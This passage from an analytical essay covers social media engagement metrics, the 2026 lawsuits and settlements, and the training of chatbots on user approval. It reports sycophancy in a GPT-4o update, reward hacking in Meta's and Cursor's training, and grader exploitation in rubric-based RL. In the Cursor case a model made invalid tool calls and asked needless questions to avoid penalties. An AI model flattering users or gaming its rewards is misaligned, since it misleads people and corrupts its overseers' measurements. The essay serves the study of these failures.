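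The team planned to launch Daisy on Instagram on March 3, 2020, with publicity meant to give the parent company some of the credit, but the launch didn't happen. A later document listed two options: go ahead with adjustments and more research, or block Daisy because it had missed commercial targets, including revenue. Instagram released it in May 2021 as an opt-in setting. The company said it was giving people a choice because some had benefited from not seeing like counts and others had found it annoying.

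That explanation has some support in the survey, since people used like counts to find posts worth looking at. It doesn't explain why the setting should be off by default for teenagers, the group Daisy was meant to help. According to Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*, state prosecutors later presented evidence that Meta, as the parent company is now called, had estimated that hiding counts would reduce advertising revenue by 1% and then declined to make it the default. Meta has long maintained that the results were inconclusive. The results for well-being were inconclusive, but a larger survey could have made them clearer.

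### Break reminders and screen-time prompts

Another Instagram feature, a reminder to take a ten-minute break after a long spell of scrolling, shows how much difference a default makes. George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on the well-being of teenagers at Instagram from 2022 to 2023, testified in federal court in August 2026 that only 0.165% of teenagers, or about one in 600, had turned it on. If the reminder had cut half an hour a day from the use of everyone who enabled it, average use among teenagers would have fallen by about three seconds a day.

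Low demand for limits is one possible explanation, but people often use limits when offered them directly, as 78% of participants did in the *Digital Addiction* experiment. These participants were adults who had agreed to join a study of their phone use, so teenagers on Instagram might have been less willing to use limits, though probably not several hundred times less.

Volichenko said he had raised the low numbers with his manager. According to Platformer, citing a Bloomberg report, the manager told him not to worry because the team existed "partially to protect the company against the upcoming lawsuits". This is one former employee's memory of a conversation, but it would explain why a feature that almost nobody used could count as a success.

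In March 2023, TikTok introduced a default 60-minute daily limit for everyone under 18, but teenagers could easily bypass it or switch it off. In TikTok's experiment, the limit cut average use by only about a minute and a half, to 107 minutes a day. A limit that teenagers could not override would have brought the average to 60 minutes or less.

The figures come from Kentucky's lawsuit. The state had blacked out the passages in its complaint that quoted TikTok's documents, but a local radio station found that it could copy and paste the text underneath. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024), an NPR report, describes how employees discussed the tool. One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent," and another employee said the aim was to contribute to daily users and retention.

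According to the Associated Press, the complaint lists three metrics by which TikTok judged the tool. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and none was a reduction in screen time. An executive had approved the tool on condition that it had minimal effect on the company's core metrics. TikTok could therefore consider the tool successful if it brought good press, even if teenagers ignored it, while a large fall in use of the app would have led the company to reconsider the design.

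TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. He said the company had introduced its default limits voluntarily.

Some of Kentucky's claims go further than the documents it quotes. The state alleges that an average user is likely to become addicted in under 35 minutes. Kentucky got this figure from TikTok's "habit moment", the point at which a new user has watched 260 videos in the first week. It multiplied 260 by eight seconds, which is how short TikTok videos can be, so a typical user would take longer. Forming a habit is also not the same as becoming addicted. The screen-time experiment is better evidence, because it measured the tool's effect. It doesn't show how much teenagers would have gained from a stricter limit, and TikTok's research, as quoted in the complaint, found only that compulsive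 use "correlates with" poor mental health.

### The verdict and the settlements

By 2026, thousands of lawsuits had accused social media companies of designing products that harm young people. The first of these personal injury claims to go to trial ended in Los Angeles in March. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) describes the plaintiff, Kaley, as a 20-year-old who blamed a childhood addiction to social media for making her mental health worse. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment.

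The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and Meta appealed in July. The company responded that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury had imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in a case about harm to children. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too.

American law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) argues that design and content can't be separated in this way, because if Instagram showed only videos of paint drying, nobody would become addicted to it, even with endless scrolling. It warns that treating every choice about how to present posts as a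 design decision would expose small websites to similar lawsuits.

The paint example shows that harm depends on content, but the ranking determines which content people see. When Facebook changed the weight on the angry reaction, people saw less misinformation even though nobody had told users to post anything different. That is a good reason to hold a company ethically responsible for its choice of metric. The warning about smaller websites deserves more weight on the separate question of whether the company should be liable in court.

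On August 26, 2026, Meta settled a federal case with 47 states, the District of Columbia and American territories for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, and settled separately with Texas for about $1 billion. Scientific American reports that Meta will definitely pay $12.7 billion over ten years, with a further $5.3 billion depending on whether YouTube and TikTok accept similar terms. These amounts total $18 billion, which apparently includes the Texas settlement. Axios' *Meta agrees to $17 billion deal, pushing new industry standards* (2026) reports that penalties could have reached $1.4 trillion if the case had gone to a verdict, so Meta had good reason to settle even if it expected to win.

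The settlement reverses several of Meta's earlier decisions:

- Instagram and Facebook will hide like counts from teenagers by default.
- Break reminders will be on by default and appear after every 15 minutes of use.
- Teenagers will have a combined limit of two hours a day on the two apps, which only a parent can extend, according to EPIC, a privacy group.
- The apps will block most features between midnight and 6 a.m. and mute most notifications during school hours.

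JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) adds that Meta must offer teenagers a feed that isn't personalised. An independent auditor will have access to company data and staff, report to a committee of state attorneys general and publish summaries. The two-hour limit lasts five years, or ten if YouTube and TikTok adopt the same restrictions, in which case it changes to one hour per app. Meta has publicly urged them to do so, and has a commercial interest in their agreeing, because teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can otherwise move to TikTok. The deactivation experiments suggest that many would, since people who gave up Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps.

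Meta will also share data from users who consent with a new independent research foundation. Researchers could eventually use it to find out whether hiding like counts makes teenagers feel better. But if every American teenager gets the new defaults at once, there will be no American control group, and researchers will have to compare teenagers' feelings before and after the change, or compare American teenagers with those in other countries. Introducing the defaults in randomly chosen places first would have given a clearer answer.

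A second Los Angeles trial, due in the autumn over the claims of two more teenagers, produced no verdict because the companies settled. TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both teenagers. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) reports that Meta settled with one just before the trial and with the other on October 30, after jury selection had begun. Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled on November 2, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). In October a New Mexico judge also ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy and hate speech. Meta says it will appeal that ruling, which concerns honesty towards users more than engagement.

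### Selected documents and disputed harm

Whistleblowers and plaintiffs' lawyers choose documents that support their case, so we can't infer from these episodes how often companies put engagement ahead of welfare. The handful of bad decisions described here come from two companies, which may also have made thousands of good ones that nobody had a reason to leak. The documents are more reliable evidence that a particular decision took place, especially when they include the test results and the arguments on both sides, as they do for Daisy.

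Haugen's papers also contain findings that favour the company. In one 2019 study, most teenagers said Instagram had a positive effect on their mental health, although those dissatisfied with their lives reported worse effects. Newspapers paid more attention to an internal statement that Instagram makes body issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Both results come from asking people how Instagram affected them, and their answers can be wrong in either direction.

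The size of the harm is still disputed. The Harvard case study cites research groups at Oxford, the University of California, Irvine, and elsewhere that have found little evidence of a link between social media use and mental health. The deactivation studies found small average benefits from quitting, mostly in adults. Meta stopped its own study, Project Mercury, after a pilot. The court cases don't resolve the dispute, because the Los Angeles jury decided only what had happened to one woman and the settlement included no finding.

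Even if the average harm turns out to be very small, the companies could not have detected a larger one with the process they used. In each case employees had noticed a possible problem, but the company could launch without passing a test on any welfare metric. Facebook built MSI in little more than a month and gave it to everyone without first showing that it did no harm. Stepanov's team had to show that its correction would not reduce MSI, and Daisy's researchers had to justify a measured loss of revenue with a benefit that their survey was too small to detect. When a loss of ad clicks is much easier to measure than an improvement in well-being, requiring proof of both will usually leave the product unchanged.

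Instagram could have narrowed that gap. Detecting an improvement of 0.02 standard deviations, about half the effect of giving up the app, would have required roughly 40,000 completed surveys in each group (16/0.02²). That is far too many for a routine test, but the Daisy experiment included millions of people, and in the spring of 2020 the company surveyed 100,000 people about how they compared themselves with others.

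## Training chatbots on user approval and return visits

Instagram used surveys and logged behaviour to judge a feature its designers had already built. A chatbot company can judge a new version of its model the same way, but it can also train the model on users' reactions. Users' approval then shapes the model's answers as well as the company's decision to launch it.

### Where user feedback enters

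OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models behind ChatGPT. Engineers start with a model that can already continue a piece of text and train it on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. Nobody can rate every response during training, so developers usually rely on a reward model fitted to past ratings.

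OpenAI uses feedback again shortly before a launch. It gives the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test and measures their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of responses, and how much they use ChatGPT. The company also runs the model through fixed sets of test questions and safety tests, and experienced staff spend time talking to it, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check".

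The weights on the reward signals matter as much as the weights in an overall evaluation criterion. Suppose someone asks about a bad business idea. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.4 on predicted approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of w, the totals are

honest answer = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w

flattering answer = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

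The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once w, the weight on the approval signal, exceeds 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. An engineer who adds the signal with a weight of 20% will see no problem, because the honest answer still scores 0.72 and the flattering one 0.66. If a colleague's separate change has the same bias and brings the total weight to 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.72 and the honest one 0.64.

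### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

Something like this seems to have happened to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024. For an update in April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed the model's memory and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

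*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose the version of ChatGPT it launched. The New York Times investigation is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many candidates and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. In an A/B test, users preferred the responses of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

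HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. One member told the Times that the team thought HH felt off because it prolonged conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI says that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But according to three employees, the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

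OpenAI had to weigh the testers' negative impressions against numbers that looked good. None of its launch tests measured sycophancy, although Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI relied on the numbers and released HH to everyone on April 24 and 25.

Users complained immediately. When one jokingly asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

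The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their ratings produces more flattery, and a test that counts those ratings then shows an improvement.

The test may even have correctly measured what the average user liked. The Times reports that the most vocal users hated HH, though most people may have been happy with it. But OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the company had a reason to withdraw HH even if it was popular.

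OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A longer test would have helped only if people tired of flattery after a few weeks instead of coming back for it.

### Mistake or intention

Some people in the AI field suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and withdrew it only because of the reaction. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) rejects this and calls the episode a training and evaluation error. He argues that reinforcement learning with several rewards improves whichever is easiest to raise, and that a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was probably too easy to raise. People press thumbs-down when they are frustrated, but he has long wondered who regularly presses thumbs-up. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably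 results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Such a person is not neutral when rating, for example, a reply that praises their own business idea.

Lambert adds that the people who train model behaviour at the leading companies told him user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". But Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for OpenAI's product team.

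In the Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) add that OpenAI's internal dashboards tracked daily active users. According to the fuller text of the article, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o from the start on users' choices between pairs of responses, collected millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on this data were not much better on internal tests of science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare anonymous answers from two models. Engineers kept using the data for later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

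Lambert and the reporters could both be right. The people who designed the rewards may never have thought about retention. But a company that builds many versions and launches the one people return to most is selecting for retention, even if no reward signal measures it.

### What OpenAI did next

The version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March. The company described it as more balanced, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates were "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

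Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, because some of the people might have become ill anyway. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That estimate doesn't show how often ChatGPT was the cause either, because it doesn't include a rate for similar people who don't use chatbots.

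In its two statements, OpenAI promised a long list of changes. Some are easier to check than others.

| Promise in spring 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launches | GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less flattering |
| Treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if A/B tests look good | Outsiders can't easily tell, because they don't see the launch decisions |
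| Give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction | Later memos set goals for daily users and LM Arena |
| Let users choose a personality | Users could do so by late 2025 |
| Take more care with deeply personal advice | GPT-5 handled mental health better, but in November 2026 OpenAI was still working on a test of relationship advice |

Some of the evidence that GPT-5 was safer comes from outside OpenAI. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the charity Common Sense Media, found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o and gave more specific advice. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence.

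But many users found GPT-5 cold, and Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman called for "better use of user signals" and gave reaching the top of LM Arena as an example of what he wanted. Schechner and colleagues report that he thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on such signals and could now benefit from the rise in engagement.

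These memos show that OpenAI's managers were still setting goals in terms of the metrics that had favoured HH. A choice between two responses on LM Arena is very short-term feedback. The memos don't prove that OpenAI abandoned its promise about long-term satisfaction, since a company can raise daily use by making its product better.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o on February 13, 2026. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people, but some objected strongly. One wrote that any model could say "I love you" but that only GPT-4o "made me feel it". These users' daily visits would look the same whether the model gave them something valuable or they had come to depend on something that did them no good.

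### Meta's heart reactions

OpenAI has published no figures for the effect of its thumbs-based reward, but Meta has given much more detail about a similar experiment. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to earn the heart-shaped "love" reactions that people can leave on the Meta AI chatbot's messages. Only about one message in a thousand gets one.

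The team chose hearts partly because hearts predicted retention. New users whose first-day feedback had a share of hearts 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. Han and colleagues adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more often.

The team then fitted a reward model to a million past responses. Across 10 versions of the chatbot, its average predictions correlated closely (0.95) with the rate of hearts in A/B tests, but the team hadn't trained any of those versions to earn hearts.

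Next, the team trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million user prompts.

| Outcome | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts received | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | Baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell. According to the paper's introduction, the method can raise hearts by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version with the 28% gain lost 16% of its helpfulness score. The smaller gain of 9.7% is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, but the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Since one person can send many prompts, the true interval is probably wider and may include zero.

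The goodbyes appeared because people often leave a heart at the end of a friendly chat. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to receive a heart. With the larger weight, the model sometimes said goodbye for no reason, and it might do so several times in a row when a user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

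But the goodbyes can't explain much of the 28% gain. If "bye" doubles a message's chance of a heart, adding it to another 2.1% of messages should raise total hearts by only about 2%. The rest probably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues also noticed. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation. A developer reading transcripts will spot pointless goodbyes, but may see nothing wrong with a model that has become slightly more encouraging to everyone.

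After training on approval, HH prolonged conversations, while Meta's models cut them short. The unwanted behaviour seems to depend on the habits of the people giving feedback, which makes it hard to predict.

### Cursor's accepted edits

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains on signals that are closer to what its users want. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the reward has to discourage them. In a simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

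0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only if the chance is above 25%. A reward that counted acceptances and ignored rejections would favour making suggestions constantly, just as Amazon's first metric for marketing emails favoured sending more of them.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and were interrupted less often.

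Cursor's Composer model carries out larger coding tasks. The company retrains it on users' responses and can release a new version as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. In an A/B test, edits by the retrained model were 2.3% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

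Two unwanted behaviours appeared during this training. Composer often has to call tools, for example to open a file, and Cursor originally discarded any example in which the call was invalid. An invalid call on a difficult task therefore avoided a bad score, and training made such calls more common until Cursor began to count them as failures. Composer also started asking unnecessary questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed it was editing less and changed the reward.

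Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in simulated tests, because real users are trying to get something done. This is a good argument when the task is coding, since programmers often discover quickly that an edit doesn't work. However, Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour, too soon to reflect a bug that appears a month later. And someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their partner can't test the advice the way a programmer tests an edit.

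### Whether people are better off

Many studies of how chatbots affect people's well-being compare people who chose to use them in different ways. In a Stanford study, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Only 12% said companionship was their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". The study appeared in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026.

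People who mainly wanted companionship had lower well-being than others who used chatbots equally intensively (coefficient −0.48, 95% interval −0.70 to −0.25). The researchers found the same pattern when they classified people by how they described the relationship or by the chat histories that 237 of them shared. The gap was wider among people who used the service intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves, but only if they named companionship as their main purpose.

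None of this shows that the chatbots made people unhappy. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, and unhappiness could have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this. Diyi Yang, whose laboratory carried out the study, was less cautious in an article from Stanford (2026), saying that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI".

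A year later, 439 of the original participants answered a second survey. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that those who were still heavily engaged with chatbots had lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for well-being at the start. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the difference. But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being at the same time, so it can't show which changed first. The estimated effects by way of time with other people were also small, at about −0.02 on a standardised scale.

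The two surveys also have opposite results for intensive use in general. People who used chatbots more intensively had higher well-being in the first survey but lower well-being in the follow-up. The two analyses adjust for different factors, and when that is enough to reverse a result, neither is strong evidence of cause and effect.

*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes another 12-month study, of adults in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness seemed to lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, and doing so seemed to make them lonelier.

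Experiments can separate these explanations, but only for factors that researchers assign at random. In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. They assigned people to text or voice versions, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that voice made no difference. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That result attracted more attention, but it is a correlation, because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT and lonely people may have talked to it for longer.

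In a study published in December 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues randomly varied the chatbot's behaviour instead. They adjusted a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken its relationship-seeking behaviour, and had people talk to different versions over four weeks. People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions more at first, but this advantage faded. Meanwhile, they became more attached to those versions and more interested in future AI companionship. A month of use did not detectably improve their psychological or social health.

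This experiment is the best evidence so far that people can increasingly want a chatbot while liking it less, a pattern close to the inconsistent preferences in Kleinberg's model. It also shows why return visits are a risky metric for a companion chatbot. They measure how much people want to come back, which rose in the experiment as enjoyment fell.

Ratings have a different weakness, because users can approve of conversations that might harm them. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, searched 1.5 million conversations for ones that might leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that didn't reflect their own values. They reported in January 2026 that severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common when people discussed relationships or how to live. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential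 for this kind of harm.

That is also only a correlation, and the researchers could see what was in a conversation but usually not what the person did afterwards. But the correlation alone is a problem for a company that wants to train on ratings, because a reward model fitted to them will tend to score such conversations highly, whatever the reason people liked them.

### What companies say they want

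OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". A spokeswoman told the Times that the company pays attention to whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Bing's engineers gave nearly the same reason for counting sessions per user, but many people now use ChatGPT for much more than looking things up.

In November 2026, The New York Times reported on an internal OpenAI document that an employee had shared with it. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of the story, reports that users ask for life advice in about 15% of ChatGPT conversations. Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026) gives the same figure. Nearly half of these conversations, or about one in 14 of all ChatGPT conversations, concern relationships and other problems between people.

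OpenAI's model behaviour team had reviewed ChatGPT's relationship advice and found serious faults. The chatbot could inflame people's emotions, start analysing a situation before it had enough context, and give firm answers to questions that have no definite answer, such as "Will he love me again?" A confident yes might well get a thumbs-up, and an A/B test would end long before anyone could find out whether the answer was true. OpenAI told the Times that it was working with mental health experts on a test of how new versions respond to difficult relationship questions.

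In June 2026, the website 404 Media published parts of a planning document for Scout, Microsoft's new AI assistant for work. 404 Media's *Microsoft Wants to 'Make People Addicted' to its New AI Assistant* reports that the first of the plan's three phases was "Make people addicted". Microsoft responded that it did not want to encourage dependency. It said in a statement, "Our goal isn't more screen time. It's more time back" (quoted in Simons, 2026, *Microsoft literally wants to 'make people addicted' to AI*).

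Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told staff that addiction was "absolutely a non goal" and that whoever was writing and leaking "this nonsense" might want to work elsewhere. 404 Media's *Satya Nadella ‘Not Sure’ Who Said Microsoft Wanted to Make Addictive AI* points out that the document named its authors, including Omar Shahine, the corporate vice president in charge of Scout.

People in software often call a product addictive when they only mean that it is very good, and Shahine's team may have done the same. But the same passage also describes building tools that make "people depend on it daily". Neither Nadella's message nor the public statement mentioned how Microsoft would measure success. If the goal is to give people more time, the company could give Scout to randomly chosen employees and test whether they finish their work faster than the rest. If it instead judges the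 team by the number of daily users, the team will still have the incentive it had before Nadella's message to make people depend on Scout.

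## Which practices carry over to tuning AI systems

Some of the practices that product companies developed work worse for AI, and a few work better. The companies developed them to choose among a few versions of a website or an app, whereas a developer who trains an AI model on a score searches through vastly more possibilities. That makes the search much more likely to find a model that scores well without meeting the true objective. On the other hand, a developer can save a model and test it again years later, which nobody can do with a social network.

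### Searching harder against the same score

Suppose a metric equals the true value of a change plus an independent error, and the true value and the error each follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. If a product team tests 20 changes and launches the one with the highest score, that change will on average score 2.6 and have a true value of 1.3. If the team tests 1,000, the winner will on average score 4.6 and have a true value of 2.3. Testing more changes makes the winning score overstate the true value by more, but it still finds a better change on average.

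Now suppose a different metric is exact except for a fault that adds 10 points to one candidate in 500, regardless of quality.

| Number of candidates | True value of the winner, normal error | True value of the winner, rare fault | Chance that the winner has the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 86% |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 2.7 | Almost 100% |

The metric with the rare fault is the better guide with 20 candidates but much worse with 1,000. A team that had only compared a few dozen launches would therefore recommend the wrong metric for training a model.

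In the last row, the true value recovers because about 200 candidates have the fault, and the best of them scores highest. If the size of the fault also varied widely, the candidate with the largest fault would score highest, and its true value would stay close to zero. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues that found all these patterns, including a decline followed by an improvement. Some errors do no harm, such as a score that is always five points too high, which still ranks every answer correctly.

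Reinforcement learning doesn't pick one answer from a batch. It makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the standard theory, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(reward/λ)

where a smaller λ means a weaker penalty and so harder optimisation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the original model gives them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% something irrelevant. If the irrelevant part is 1 for the worst answer and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

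| Training | Share of worst answer | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.74 |
| Moderate (λ = 0.1) | 9% | 0.82 |
| Hard (λ = 0.02) | 86% | 0.47 |

Moderate training mostly replaces the mediocre answer with the good one, so a developer who checked at that point would be encouraged. Harder training then turns an answer that almost never appeared before into the usual one.

### What happens in real training

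Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall at OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as the "gold standard" in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, optimised a language model against these smaller models, and scored the resulting answers with the gold standard. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while those from the gold standard rose and then fell.

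When they picked the best of n answers, the gain in the gold score followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The decline can be gentle. If the peak came at the best of 1,000, the best of 60,000 would still keep 91% of the peak gain. But reinforcement learning can move a model much further than picking from a batch, and it follows a different formula.

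Larger reward models and more data raised the peak gold-standard score, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model had about the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues also note that normally distributed error can't explain a fall in the score, so the reward models must have had another kind of error. Because the gold standard was itself a model, the experiment couldn't show what happens when an answer fools people.

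Those experiments used versions of GPT-3, but newer methods have the same problem. Developers now often use an AI grader to score open-ended answers against a rubric, a checklist written for each prompt. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical rubrics improved on a separate, harder medical test until about step 240, when it scored 31.2%. By step 600, its test score had fallen to about 28%, while the score it was trained to optimise had risen to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

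*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared the cheap grader used in training with a panel of three leading models that marked the same answers but were not used in training. Before training, the two agreed on 83% of medical criteria. Of the criteria that the training grader judged the model had newly learned to satisfy, all three panel models rejected 39% at first and 65% by the end. One common error was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the answers that training will produce. Bing's method of checking metrics against past experiments has the same limitation when the next change is unlike the old ones.

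A stronger grader, which agreed with the panel 92% of the time, made about a seventh as many of these errors, and its error rate didn't rise during training. But no grader could fix the gaps in the rubrics. Strong judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while those who didn't use it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. In a surrogate index, this would be a failure of surrogacy, because training changed quality in ways the rubric didn't cover.

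The practical advice is to track a better measure that isn't used in training, and to stop training when that measure peaks. With the cheap grader, the training score kept rising almost to the last checkpoint, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a less expensive signal. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This signal tracked the panel's scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 training steps of them.

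Developers can also update the proxy, as Google does every five or six months. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round brings a smaller gain than the last.

### Guardrails inside training and before launch

A guardrail on a product stops a launch after the engineers have built the feature. In AI training, a developer can also build the limit into the reward. In the earlier example of the bad business idea, the flattering answer won by 0.72 to 0.64 when predicted approval had a weight of 40%. If the developer stops rewarding approval above 0.5, the flattering answer's 0.9 counts as only 0.5, and the totals become

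honest answer = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64

flattering answer = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.56

and the honest answer wins. Any cap below 0.7 would work here, while a higher one would change nothing.

Ted Moskovitz and colleagues tested a more flexible version in 2023 on a small dialogue model. Each part of the reward had a threshold beyond which a higher score was no longer useful, and its weight adjusted automatically during training to keep the model from going past it. They found that the thresholds depend on one another, because the parts of a reward are often correlated, so a developer can't set each one separately. They also needed an independent measure of quality to find the thresholds, and a developer without one has to guess.

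Tests of a model's behaviour are closer to ordinary guardrails. When OpenAI launched the flattering GPT-4o update, it already had tests for hallucination and deception, but says it used them more to track overall progress than to block launches. If a test can't block a launch, managers can go ahead despite a poor result because the A/B test went well.

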